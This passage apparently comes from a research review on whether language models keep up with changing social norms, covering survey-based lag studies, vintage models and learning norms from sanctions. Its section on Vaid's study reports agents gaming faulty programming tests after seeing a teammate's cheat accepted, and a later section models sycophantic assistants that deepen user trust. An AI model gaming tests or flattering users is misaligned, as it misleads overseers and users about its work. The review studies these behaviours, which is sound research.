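In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested both kinds of knowledge against the World Values Survey, which interviews people in each country every few years in rounds called waves. They chose 40 countries with at least three waves between about 1999 and 2023, giving 134 combinations of country and wave. They used ten of the survey's questions, such as how important God is in the respondent's life and whether homosexuality is ever justifiable. The answers place each country on a map whose axes are the survey's two scales, traditional to secular and survival to self-expression. The average country is 0.40 units from the centre.

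The researchers then put the same questions to four models from 2026. Each prompt described a population, such as adults living in Argentina in 2017, and asked what share of them would choose each answer, rather than asking for the model's own opinion. One version of the prompt named the country and year, another named only the country, and a third named neither. The researchers asked each question ten times, averaged the results, and placed the averages on the map by the same method as the survey answers.

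| Model | Distance from latest survey position | Average lag, years | Average lag, waves | Countries where the latest wave was closest | Share of real movement, ten steadily changing countries | Reversals reproduced, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.153 | 4.5 | 0.67 | 56% | 56% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 7.0 | 0.97 | 36% | 45% | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.193 | 6.0 | 0.89 | 42% | 58% | 2 |
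| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.238 | 4.7 | 0.69 | 58% | 68% | 0 |

When the prompt named only the country, the models came fairly close to its latest survey position. When the prompt named no country, they were off by 0.49 to 0.62 units, so they were clearly using what they had learned about each country when it was named. But errors varied widely between countries. The typical error was 0.09 for Iran and 0.40 for Thailand, and four of the five worst results were for countries in East and Southeast Asia.

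All the interviews took place by 2023, and the latest in the United States were in 2017. The models came out years later and may have been trained on the published results, so their accuracy doesn't show how well they would represent norms that changed after training.

### A lag that errors could produce

To estimate how out of date the models were, Daryani and colleagues prompted each one without giving a year and found the survey wave closest to its answer. On average, that wave was 4.5 to 7.0 years older than the country's latest one, so the models appear to lag by several years.

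But the closest wave can never be later than the latest wave. If a model errs towards a country's past, the measure records a lag, and if it errs in the opposite direction, the measure records zero. The errors don't cancel out, so even a model that picked waves at random would show a lag. The researchers used the 36 countries whose values had moved noticeably, of which 22 have three waves and 14 have four. A random choice among three waves is one wave behind on average, and a random choice among four is one and a half waves behind. Over all 36 countries, that comes to

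(22 × 1 + 14 × 1.5) / 36 ≈ 1.19 waves

The models' lags of 0.67 to 0.97 waves are better than this, but Claude's is not much better. The latest wave was closest to Claude's answer in 36% of countries, compared with the 30% expected from random choice.

A fairer comparison is with a model that has no lag but makes ordinary errors. Suppose that a country moves a distance d along a straight line between waves, and that the model's answers scatter around the latest position with standard deviation σ. An answer is closer to an earlier wave whenever it falls short by more than d/2. With three waves, the expected lag is

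Φ(−d/2σ) + Φ(−3d/2σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A fourth wave adds Φ(−5d/2σ). If the typical error is as large as the distance between waves, this perfectly up-to-date model shows an average lag of 0.38 waves over the 36 countries. If the error is twice as large, the lag is 0.67 waves, the same as Gemini's.

This is only a rough guide, because real paths bend and their steps vary in length. In the six countries where Daryani and colleagues confirmed a reversal, the steps around the turn average between 0.08 and 0.25 units. The models' errors are about the same size, so error alone could account for roughly half of the measured lag. The researchers test whether the average lag is above zero, a test that almost any model that makes mistakes would pass. They don't compare their figures with the lag that error alone would produce.

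The direction of the errors is better evidence. Nearly every country in the sample moved towards secular and self-expression values over the period, so a model that reflected older values should place countries too low on both axes. On the self-expression axis, three of the models placed countries too high, and Gemini showed no bias. On the secular axis, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 placed countries slightly too low, by about 0.05 units, while Qwen placed them too high. When the researchers averaged distances across countries, all four models were closest to the latest wave and further from each older one. The models are inaccurate in places, but it isn't clear that they are several years behind.

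### Half of the change

The models did much worse at describing how countries had changed. Ten countries, including Germany, Brazil and Thailand, had moved steadily in one direction. When the prompts named the survey years, the models showed these countries moving only 45% to 68% of the real distance. They also overstated the movement of four countries that had hardly changed. Naming the year of the latest survey made the models' placements no more accurate than naming the country alone.

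The models usually got the general direction right, moving within 90° of the real change for 83% to 92% of countries. But a model could do well on this measure by moving every society toward more secular and self-expressive values. To check for this, Daryani and colleagues shuffled each model's steps among the periods between surveys. If the steps reflect when a country changed, they should match the real ones less well after shuffling. The match did worsen for Gemini and, just barely, for Claude. GPT-5.5 showed a significant effect only in the 14 countries with four survey waves, and Qwen, which moved countries furthest, never showed one.

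The models did worst on reversals, where a country's values moved one way and then turned back, as happened in India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. A model counted as reproducing a reversal if it turned by at least 120° at the right wave and covered at least half the real distance around the turn. The models did this in 4 of 24 cases. In Zimbabwe's case, Claude turned almost straight back at the right point but covered only 19% of the distance.

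Even without the distance requirement, only seven of the 24 cases had a sharp enough turn. Two steps in random directions would make such a turn a third of the time, or in eight cases. Chance would probably have produced fewer than eight here because the models' steps mostly pointed the same way, but seven sharp turns are still weak evidence that the models had learned about the reversals.

This weakens the hope that a model can learn how a community revises its norms from the record of past revisions. A model that has learned only that the kitchen forum keeps tightening its rules will be wrong in the year the moderators relax them. Daryani and colleagues point out that the models may contain more history than a prompt elicits when it gives only a date. The prompt also told the models to reply only with numbers, and a model might do better if it first wrote out what had happened in Zimbabwe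 between the surveys.

### Predicting the next survey

Some researchers have asked models to predict the results of surveys conducted after their training. In the single-author working paper *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Ghenis (2026) used the General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972. The share of respondents who said same-sex relations were "not wrong at all" rose from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. Ghenis gave GPT-4o a series of these figures and asked for the 2024 result. It predicted 69%, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 72%, but the actual figure was 55%.

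A straight line through the last two figures in the prompt, 57% in 2018 and 62% in 2021, reaches 67% in 2024. GPT-4o's prediction was slightly higher. The prompt left out the 2022 result of 61%, which might have made a careful forecaster more cautious. Part of the fall since 2018 may come from the survey's move from in-person interviews to mainly online questionnaires. The change of method can't explain the whole fall, because by Ghenis's account the survey used the same method in 2022 and 2024, and the share still fell by six points.

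In another of Ghenis's tests, a version of GPT-3.5 extended 16 trends from 2010 to 2024. Its predictions were off by 6.4 percentage points on average, compared with 9.2 for a forecast of no change. Its largest errors mostly came from predicting too little change. For example, support for legal abortion for any reason rose from 44% to 60%, but the model predicted 46%. The models in the 40-country study, which are several years newer, also understated change. But Ghenis's models are old, and a single reversal is weak evidence.

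Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Their 250 questions came from polls that nine pollsters conducted in October and early November 2026, after developers had trained all the models. They expressed a model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would give an equally good estimate:

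r = V / G

Here V is the average variance of one person's answer and G is the model's average squared error. The models were as accurate as samples of between 7 and 49 people. On a question that splits the public 60 to 40, a sample of 49 people is typically off by about seven percentage points.

The models did better on these new questions than on 961 older ones, where their estimates were as accurate as a poll of 6 to 23 people. They did better mainly because the new polls came mostly from the United States and Western Europe, where models are more accurate. So there is no sign that being a few months out of date makes models much worse at estimating public opinion. But most opinions don't change much in a few months, so this result is little evidence of how accurate a frozen model would be ten years from now.

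A recent poll was far more useful than a model. For 44 questions that an American weekly poll had repeated within five weeks, the earlier result alone was as informative as surveying 286 people, compared with 18 to 86 people for the models' estimates. When Bang and colleagues put the earlier result in the prompt, Claude Fable 5.2 adjusted it by less than one point on average, and its estimates were as informative as surveying 390 people. This supports the most modest form of continual feedback, putting a recent figure in the prompt, at least on questions that pollsters keep asking.

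Comparing models with one another would do little to help a developer detect the models' errors. When the best model in the study missed by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Such shared errors also make disagreement among models a less reliable way to flag an open case such as the kettle review.

### New insults

Insults keep changing, unlike survey questions, whose wording pollsters try to keep the same for decades. A forum may therefore need a moderation model that recognises new insults even if its ban on abuse stays the same. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on this problem. One of their examples is the British word "gammon", which used to mean only ham and became a political insult.

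In their first experiment, the models classified Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 as hateful or harmless. The researchers scored each year with F1, which combines precision P, the share of flagged posts that really are hateful, with recall R, the share of hateful posts that the model flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Most models scored lower on hateful posts from later years and higher on harmless ones. On hateful posts, the score of GPT-4o, the best model overall, fell from 0.76 to 0.60. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models depend too much on what words used to mean.

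A simpler explanation for much of the fall is that hateful posts were rarer in the 2022 sample. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, failed to catch a single hateful post in any year, yet its score on harmless posts rose from 0.67 in 2017 to 0.83 in 2022. If it labelled everything harmless, those scores imply that hateful posts made up about half of the 2017 sample and only 29% of the 2022 sample. When hateful posts are rarer, a larger share of the posts a model flags are harmless, which lowers F1 even if the model distinguishes the two kinds as well as before. GPT-4o's scores for 2017 imply that it caught about 81% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged about 31% of harmless ones. The same rates with the 2022 mix would give an F1 of about 0.63, close to its actual score of 0.60. Changing language may also have lowered the scores, but probably not by much.

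The second experiment is more convincing because it changes one thing at a time. The researchers replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a newly coined word that had the same meaning. Six of the 20 models changed their verdict on more than 10% of the sentences, and GPT-4o did so on 9.4%. A model's rank on four standard hate speech tests had no clear relation to its rank in either experiment, so a developer could not use those tests to choose a model that handles new language well. All the models are now old, and newer ones may handle new words better.

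Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained small models on web text from single years. Each model predicted text from nearby years best and got gradually worse with distance. Models trained on earlier years predicted later text worse than models trained on later years predicted earlier text. This suggests that a frozen model goes out of date gradually rather than on a particular date. But the study covers text in general, and a model's grasp of vocabulary might go out of date faster or slower than its grasp of values.

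### Models that stop in 1930

A more drastic way to study staleness is to train a model only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a "vintage" model trained on English text published before 1931. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) reproduces Talkie's advice that a gentleman paying visits should leave his own card, take none of the lady's, and call no more than once a fortnight in winter.

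Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, had 240 people in the United States and Britain talk to either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its verdicts on moral questions adapted from old opinion polls. One question was whether it is good or bad for a married woman to take a paid job when her husband can support the household. Before and after the task, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much people a hundred years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who talked to Talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who talked to GPT-5.5.

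Talkie changed how people saw the past, but Yakura and colleagues themselves warn that talking to such a model doesn't establish what people in 1930 believed. Part of the problem is who wrote the text. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark for models that represent the past, describes the written record as a biased sample of past behaviour. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that TypewriterLM, a model whose training text stops in 1913, was trained almost entirely on library books. Few servants wrote books about customs such as visiting cards, so the corpus probably contains little of their views.

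Old prejudices can also be hard to notice. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. The smaller model responded to the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia" with a stock antisemitic figure, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one, given the neutral opening of a Warsaw news report, produced a birth notice. A developer who tried only neutral prompts could easily conclude that such a model had no outdated attitudes.

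Later knowledge can also leak into models trained on historical text. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie correctly names the US president in 1936, although its training text is supposed to end six years earlier. They attribute some of this leakage to the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, because developers often use modern models for that stage. To avoid this, they built TypewriterLM's training answers from words in documents written before 1913.

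Removing present-day influences from a modern model is harder still. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that prompting a current model with examples of period prose did not make it write in period style. After further training on such prose, the model's output fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell it from real historical text. These findings are a reason for caution about ProgressGym's models of past centuries, which started from a modern model.

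If researchers can control the leaks, historical models offer a good test of whether a model can learn how norms change. They could give Talkie the news and arguments of the 1960s about married women's work and see whether its judgment changed as people's did. A current model's training data already shows how the debate ended. Talkie is fairly weak, though, so a failure might only mean that it couldn't follow the arguments.

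### Describing a norm and acting on it

Surveys record people's stated opinions, whereas norms show in how people respond to each other's behavior. Suppose 70% of the kitchen forum's members say in a poll that affiliate links are harmless, but the moderators delete every such link and the members put up with it. A model that predicted the poll perfectly would be wrong about the forum's rule against them.

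A model can also describe a rule correctly without following it. A chatbot might explain that the forum's moderators have forbidden affiliate links since 2024, then include one when a user asks it to write a blender review for the forum. The explanation draws on what the model has learned about the forum, while the review also depends on the years of reviews with links in its training data and on what raters rewarded. The 40-country study measures only the ability to describe norms, because the models had to say what a population would say.

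Developers sometimes want a chatbot to describe a society's values without acting on all of them. In a country where most people think homosexuality is never justifiable, a chatbot should be able to report that accurately, but it doesn't follow that it should condemn a gay user who asks for advice. A high score for describing a society's values doesn't show which of those values the chatbot should act on.

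Researchers could use the forum to test separately whether a model can describe the current norm and whether it follows that norm. For posts from before and after the 2024 change, they would give the model the threads up to each post's date, ask whether the moderators would delete the post, and then have the model write a review for a member to publish that day. They could count how many new rulings it takes before the model's answers change, and how many more before it stops adding links to reviews.

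The test would need some posts that the change did not affect, because otherwise a model that became stricter about everything would look up to date. It should also include a rule that the moderators tightened and later relaxed, since the survey models handled reversals so poorly. Because the share of forbidden posts may change from year to year, the researchers should report missed violations and false alarms separately instead of combining them in a score like F1.

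This would still be a test of changed norms. The researchers need the moderators' 2025 ruling to score a model's verdict on the kettle review. A model that said "delete" in January 2024 would get full marks whether the ban already covered the review or the moderators had not yet decided.

Researchers could make a little more progress with the dispositionalist's test by showing each moderator the review privately before any discussion. If the moderators split evenly, the researchers could use Bang and colleagues' measure for polls to check whether the model also predicts an even split. A model that passed could at least identify when to leave the question to the moderators.

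## Whether a model can learn a norm from how others react

A model with outdated knowledge of the kitchen forum's norms could still behave well there if it noticed how people reacted to its posts. New members often get by without reading ten years of threads because they see what the moderators delete and whom the regulars ignore, and adjust. A model that could do the same would need less stored knowledge of norms, and it could adjust without waiting for its developers to retrain it on people's ratings.

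### Norms as shared grounds for punishment

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, thinks developers should build AI systems that can learn norms from how others react. Her theory, which she developed with the political scientist Barry Weingast, treats a norm as a shared classification of conduct that a group backs up with sanctions. A sanction is any response that leaves the offender worse off, from mockery to expulsion. Under the theory, sanctions have to come from third parties as well as victims. If the only people on a forum who ever complained about a shop were the customers it had cheated, the forum would have no norm against cheating.

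In this theory, people obey because they expect others to punish disobedience, so the theory has to explain why anyone bothers to punish a stranger. People may enjoy it, fear that others will punish them if they don't, or want to show that they still support the rules. They also have to agree on what to punish, and for this they rely on what Hadfield calls classification institutions. In a small band of hunter-gatherers, the institution may be talk around a fire. Large societies have courts and legislatures, and the forum has moderators. In the simulations in *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) calls such institutions "altars". An altar has authority only because everybody knows that everybody else will consult it before deciding what to punish.

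In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell describe what a newcomer needs in such a group. They call it normative competence, the ability to detect sanctions, trace them to the conduct that provoked them, and adjust. They also define it more exactly. Take all the communities that an agent, meaning an AI system that acts on its own over many steps, might have to join. The agent is competent to within ε if, on average over those communities,

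(value achieved by an agent that knows the norms) − (value achieved by this agent) ≤ ε

where value counts both success at the agent's task and the cost of any sanctions. If the only way to discover a rule is to break it, ε can't reach zero. On a forum with twenty unwritten rules of that kind, even a perfect learner might lose twenty posts. An agent that also learned from other people's deletions would lose far fewer.

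A competent agent might still cheat whenever it could get away with it, so competence is not the same as compliance. Compliance means keeping to the community's classification even when nobody is likely to punish a breach.

### Why Hadfield expects stored values to fail

Hadfield accepts that people have a mental picture of their community's norms and that training could extract it. She objects that the picture goes out of date, and that people keep checking theirs against what others do. Her example is mask-wearing during the Covid pandemic, when the norm kept changing and the pressure to change it came from many sources.

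Like contracts, written principles have gaps. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, people fill these gaps by appealing to laws and customs, which have gaps of their own, so societies also need institutions, such as courts, to rule on individual cases. On this view, a chatbot's constitution lacks such an institution. Court rulings are not always predictable in advance, so Hadfield wants agents to predict rulings and others' reactions at the moment they act.

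Arbitrary norms, which Hadfield calls "silly rules", strengthen her case. A system might work out from general knowledge that any lasting group will punish fraud, but not that one forum expects every review to end with a score out of seven. In her earlier work with Hadfield-Menell, these rules helped hold groups together, perhaps because they give members frequent, easily obtained evidence that others still enforce the rules.

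*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) defines norms as partly arbitrary, so a pattern of conduct counts as a norm only if similar communities could have settled on a different one. The paper cites a survey of more than 300 Indian villages, where nearly everyone in a village divided the harvest between landowner and labourer on the same terms. The terms differed between villages, even those with similar soil and rainfall. A model that knew all about a village's soil and rainfall would still have to watch what people there did to learn how they divided the harvest.

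### A newcomer that gets no response

In *Reading the Room* (2026), Wynn, Satija and colleagues, including Hadfield, tested whether language models can learn silly rules from sanctions alone. They drew up 48 rules for writing messages, such as including a dagger symbol, using fewer than 30 words, replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal", and starting every message with "gramblix".

In each run, two agents running on GPT-5 Nano knew and followed the rule. They discussed 50 hard multiple-choice questions with a newcomer running on Gemma-3 4B, a small model. If the newcomer's last message followed the rule, the others shared their answers and reasoning, which made the newcomer more accurate. If it broke the rule, they replied only "No response." The newcomer mostly watched at first and had to take part more often as the run went on.

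With nothing but a memory of its last ten discussions, the newcomer hardly ever followed the rule, and its accuracy stayed below 30%. A version of Claude Sonnet in the same position also mostly failed. The researchers then added a "normative module", a separate step in which a language model rewrites the newcomer's message before the others see it. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit rewrites the message to match the patterns in past discussions.
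- Infer + Edit first writes down what the rule seems to be and then applies it.
- Theory of Mind also estimates what each of the other agents believes the rule to be.
- Contrastive compares the insiders' messages with the newcomer's messages that met with a refusal.

Direct Edit did best, with 61% of messages following the rule on average. The model inside the module mattered as well. Gemma 4 31B averaged 69% across the modules, compared with about 35% for Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 Nano. Results also varied widely between types of rule:

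| What the rule requires | Example | Messages that followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a symbol, emoji or fixed phrase | Include a tick | 61% |
| Adding an invented word, or starting or ending in a set way | Begin with "gramblix" | About 45% |
| Reaching a minimum count | Use "AI" at least three times | 42% |
| Controlling the message as a whole | Write fewer than 30 words | 32% |
| Replacing a word throughout | Write "drendal" for "and" | 30% |
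| Hitting an exact count | Use "true" exactly twice | 17% |

Some of these failures probably happened after the model had inferred the rule. For example, a model could infer that it has to use "true" exactly twice and still miscount. It is harder to explain why Qwen3 8B with Direct Edit followed a rule to begin with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but followed the same rule with the word "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time.

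Wynn and colleagues conclude that memory is not enough and that a model needs a component dedicated to norms. Their published prompts suggest a simpler explanation for part of the improvement. The prompts for three of the four modules said that the group had a hidden rule, and the Theory of Mind prompt also recommended looking for symbols and emoticons. The newcomer without a module was told only to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others wouldn't engage. A person who kept getting "No response." would probably come to suspect a rule, and the models failed to do so. But one more sentence in the prompt might have fixed much of this failure. The Contrastive module also had an instruction to avoid special characters, which many of the rules required, and this may explain some of its zero scores.

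### Habits that nobody enforces

In another test, the insiders also had habits, such as adding a star, that didn't affect whether anyone answered. The modules copied these habits along with the rule, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the rule. The better a module followed the rule, the more it copied the habits. In one run where the rule was to include a lightning bolt, the Theory of Mind module wrote that every message needed a lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

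Psychologists call the copying of pointless actions over-imitation, and it can be quite sensible. Let p be the probability that the group requires a habit, L the loss from exclusion and c the cost of copying. Copying is worthwhile when

p × L > c

and a star costs almost nothing. Wynn and colleagues therefore made copying expensive. They limited messages to 200 words and gave the insiders long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Preschool children copy fewer pointless actions when copying costs them something. The models went on copying, and both their accuracy and their rule-following fell steeply. For Gemma 4 31B, which had done best, both fell by more than half.

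The models had evidence that they could drop the habits, because each habit belonged to only one insider and the models could see the other get full answers without it. Direct Edit's copying is weak evidence of poor judgment, because it was instructed to match past discussions. The result is stronger evidence of poor judgment in the modules that had to identify the rule.

All of this concerns a small newcomer and rules about the form of a message, but the forum's ban on advertising depends on what a review says and whether its writer has used the product. A bare "No response." also contains less information than many real corrections.

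A model that picked up the habits of the forum's regulars would do no harm if they liked to sign off with a joke, but it would do some harm if several of them were praising products they had never used and nobody had noticed.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how agents respond when a teammate breaks a rule. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was wrong, so no honest solution could pass. The instructions forbade gaming the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, though about 80% of the agents were separate runs of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

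When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' work. Among those who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Many agents still cheated after seeing a cheat rejected. In one experiment, adding to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate cut cheating from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw them went on to cheat.

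These agents' instructions stated the rule, so Vaid was testing whether they would follow a norm, not whether they could discover one. An agent that copies an accepted cheat may be reading its surroundings well, since it has just seen that the system doesn't enforce the rule. Hadfield could call such an agent competent but not compliant. This explanation doesn't apply to an agent that copies a rejected cheat.

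Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, which would explain why the label made such a large difference. The record may also have shown agents how to cheat. Honest code always failed the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat was the only example of code that passed, and an agent trying to pass could use it regardless of its label. Removing the labels from a record barely reduced cheating, from 81 of 84 agents to 74.

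The results on the next problem fit both explanations. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated again on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. In networks of 256 agents where nobody labelled anything, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but every agent followed the rule on the second. Perhaps agents copy an unlabelled cheat only as a method for one problem, but infer from an accepted one that cheating is all right.

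Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

### Better results from stronger models

The experiments on silly rules and on cheating both suggest that models copy what they see more readily than they learn from sanctions. But *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), another study Hadfield took part in, found that stronger models can learn a fair amount from sanctions.

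In their simulation, a newcomer runs errands in a café whose customers follow one of 50 hidden norms, such as leaving only by the left-hand door or moving only on even-numbered turns. Anyone who breaks the norm gets a red cross for one turn. After 200 turns, the researchers freeze the newcomer's stated belief about the norm and give it new errands whose shortest route always breaks the norm.

Claude Opus 5 completed these errands without violating the norm 55.3% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 44.0%. A route-planning program that ignored the norm never succeeded. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, it succeeded 90.7% of the time, so its main difficulty was discovering the norm. Small open models hardly ever succeeded, which makes it risky to generalise from the small newcomer in *Reading the Room*.

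Li and colleagues also ran their own version of the over-imitation test. They took the eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the other customers a pointless habit that nobody punished. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and its score stayed perfect on six of the eight norms. Using only the model's best norms made the test easier, but the result shows that a model can tell an enforced rule from a common habit.

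The models learned mostly from their own penalties. Other customers' penalties improved their beliefs less, and unpunished conduct hardly improved them. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, came to believe that nobody was allowed to move within six squares of someone from another social group. Other customers made 173 such moves without a penalty, but the model kept its belief until it was penalized itself. The set-up may have contributed, because the model's memory kept a record of violations but dropped ordinary moves after ten turns, and the prompt drew attention to the newcomer's own penalties.

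### Why a sanction might teach a model little

A sanction works only if it affects something that matters to its target. Anagnou and Salge say that an agent has a stake in something if the agent acts differently when others threaten that thing. A forum member whose posts go unanswered loses company and standing. The newcomer in *Reading the Room* lost help with a quiz, and it isn't clear that a language model acts as though losing that help matters. Some of the model's failures may therefore come from having no stake in what the sanction takes away, rather than from being unable to trace the sanction to the rule.

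Models may also respond better to words than to penalties. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had small models play a game in which each player decides how much to put into a shared pot. Players who gave little got poor ratings and then fewer chances to join good groups, but this barely changed how much they gave next. Letting the groups talk before each round had an effect nearly six times as large. The penalties were mild, however, because players were rarely excluded.

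Vaid found something similar when an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule. The warning cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. It was much less effective after the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated despite it.

The evidence so far suggests that models learn less from a penalty alone than from an example or an explicit correction, and that the strongest models learn more from penalties than small ones do. This is another reason for moderators to say why they delete posts.

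### Norms that lapse and cases without reactions

Neither Wynn and colleagues nor Li and colleagues changed a norm during a run, so their studies didn't test whether a model can keep up with change. Their results suggest that a model would learn about a new prohibition more easily than about the end of an old one. If the moderators start forbidding affiliate links, a model that posts one will have it removed. If they later allow the links again without announcing it, a model that has stopped posting them will never learn this from its own experience. It would have to notice that other people's links now stay up, which is the kind of evidence the models in the café used least. A model that learned mainly from its own penalties would therefore keep acquiring prohibitions and rarely drop one.

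Hadfield and her co-authors propose new institutions for open cases such as the kettle review, where there are no authoritative reactions yet. Citizens' panels, experts or juries would maintain written standards, collect judged examples, and answer agents' questions. Sometimes an agent would get a prediction of what a jury would say, and real juries would regularly check these predictions. Unlike the public consultations that AI companies run, these bodies would have members chosen by a democratic procedure, and their standing would come from people's acceptance of that procedure. On the forum, a moderator who replied to the assistant's questions would do the same job on a small scale.

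### Learning a norm and having a say in it

An agent that read every sanction correctly would know what the forum punishes, but members can also complain about a deletion, propose another rule, or break a rule on purpose and argue that it is unfair. Schlangen and Brandom treat this kind of challenge as part of what it means to take part in a norm. Hadfield wants AI agents to align with human institutions, but she treats whether agents should ever vote, sit on juries or otherwise shape those institutions as a separate question for people to decide. She compares agents to people who move to a new country, who are subject to its laws as soon as they arrive and can use its courts, but may have to become citizens before they can vote.

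A model's ability to take part in setting norms doesn't settle whether it should have a say in them. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), simulated agents punish one another, propose norms in plain language and vote on the proposals. That doesn't entitle them to vote on the kitchen forum's rules. The moderator who spent 2024 at sea knows those rules badly but still has every right to argue for changing them.

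It may be difficult to have AI agents help enforce norms without also letting them shape those norms. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that agents should join in third-party punishment, for example by refusing to deal with a supplier that ignores court orders. Otherwise, it argues, people would have less reason to obey the law as AI agents replaced human business partners. It also says that agents are not citizens and should not press partisan views on the people they deal with. But in Hadfield's theory, a norm exists only as long as members keep punishing breaches of it. An assistant that reported every affiliate link would help keep the ban on them in force, whether or not anyone had given the assistant a say in it.

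## What happens when AI influences the norms it learns

Even an assistant that only answers questions can affect the forum's ban on affiliate links, because members who ask it what the forum allows may believe its answer. If its developers then use those members' judgments to update it, they are basing the update partly on the assistant's own earlier answers.

This upsets the arithmetic behind continual feedback, where the 0.5/√n limit on chance error assumes that members' errors are independent. Members who consult the same assistant share some of its errors. If the correlation between any two judgments is ρ, then n judgments are worth only

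n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.01, which would be hard to notice, 10,000 judgments are worth 99, and the typical error is about five percentage points instead of half a point. An assistant may also change where opinion is heading, and this formula says nothing about that.

### A user and an assistant who follow each other

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of the problem. Everyone in it has a personal assistant. V stands for the user's values, M for the assistant's model of those values, and E for the environment, meaning the values that would serve the user best in present conditions. Each is a list of 60 numbers in their simulations, but a single number is enough to follow the argument. The assistant influences the user at rate a and updates its model of her at rate r, and she learns from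 experience at rate w:

change in V per step = a(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M per step = r(V − M)

Experience moves the user towards E, and the assistant moves her towards its picture of her. That picture is always out of date because it takes time to update.

Suppose E moves at a constant speed v. Eventually V and M move at the same speed, each a fixed distance behind. For M to keep up, r(V − M) must equal v, so the assistant is v/r behind the user. Putting this into the first equation gives w(E − V) = v + av/r, and therefore

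user's lag behind E = v(a + r)/(rw)

assistant's lag behind E = v(a + r + w)/(rw)

By default, the simulations use a = r = 0.1, w = 0.05 and a drift of 0.002 per step. The table compares those settings with three others.

| Assistant | a | r | User's lag | Assistant's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no influence | 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Default settings | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Updates ten times more slowly | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
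| Frozen | 0.1 | 0 | keeps growing | keeps growing |

The user's lag also equals (v/w)(1 + a/r), so the assistant's effect on it depends on the ratio of the assistant's influence, a, to the rate of updating, r. The assistant doubles her lag at the default settings and multiplies it by eleven when updating is slower.

The lag formulas divide by r, so they don't cover a frozen assistant, but the two equations do. If r is 0, M stays where it started. The user's speed settles at w/(a + w) of E's speed, which is one third here. After 1,000 steps, E has moved 2 units and the user about 0.66. The user and the assistant both fall further behind E for as long as it keeps moving.

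### Why users don't notice

In the model, users decide how much to rely on the assistant by how well it matches their own values. The probability that a user delegates a task is

P = exp(−5(V − M)²)

At the default settings, the gap between the user and the assistant is only 0.02, so the user delegates to the assistant 99.8% of the time, even though both are behind the community's current norms. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

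They also prove that more influence always makes things worse in this model. They measure total error as

(1 − P) × (user's lag)² + P × (assistant's lag)²

The gap between user and assistant is v/r, which doesn't depend on a, so P doesn't either. Both lags grow with a, so the error does too, and it is smallest when the AI has no influence.

Flattery makes the trap harder to detect. Tomašev and colleagues add a sycophancy term s, between 0 and 1, by replacing the 5 in the formula for P with 5(1 − s). With the slowly updating assistant, the gap is 0.2. If s is 0, the user delegates 82% of the time. If s is 0.9, she delegates 98% of the time, because the assistant seems to agree with her more than it does.

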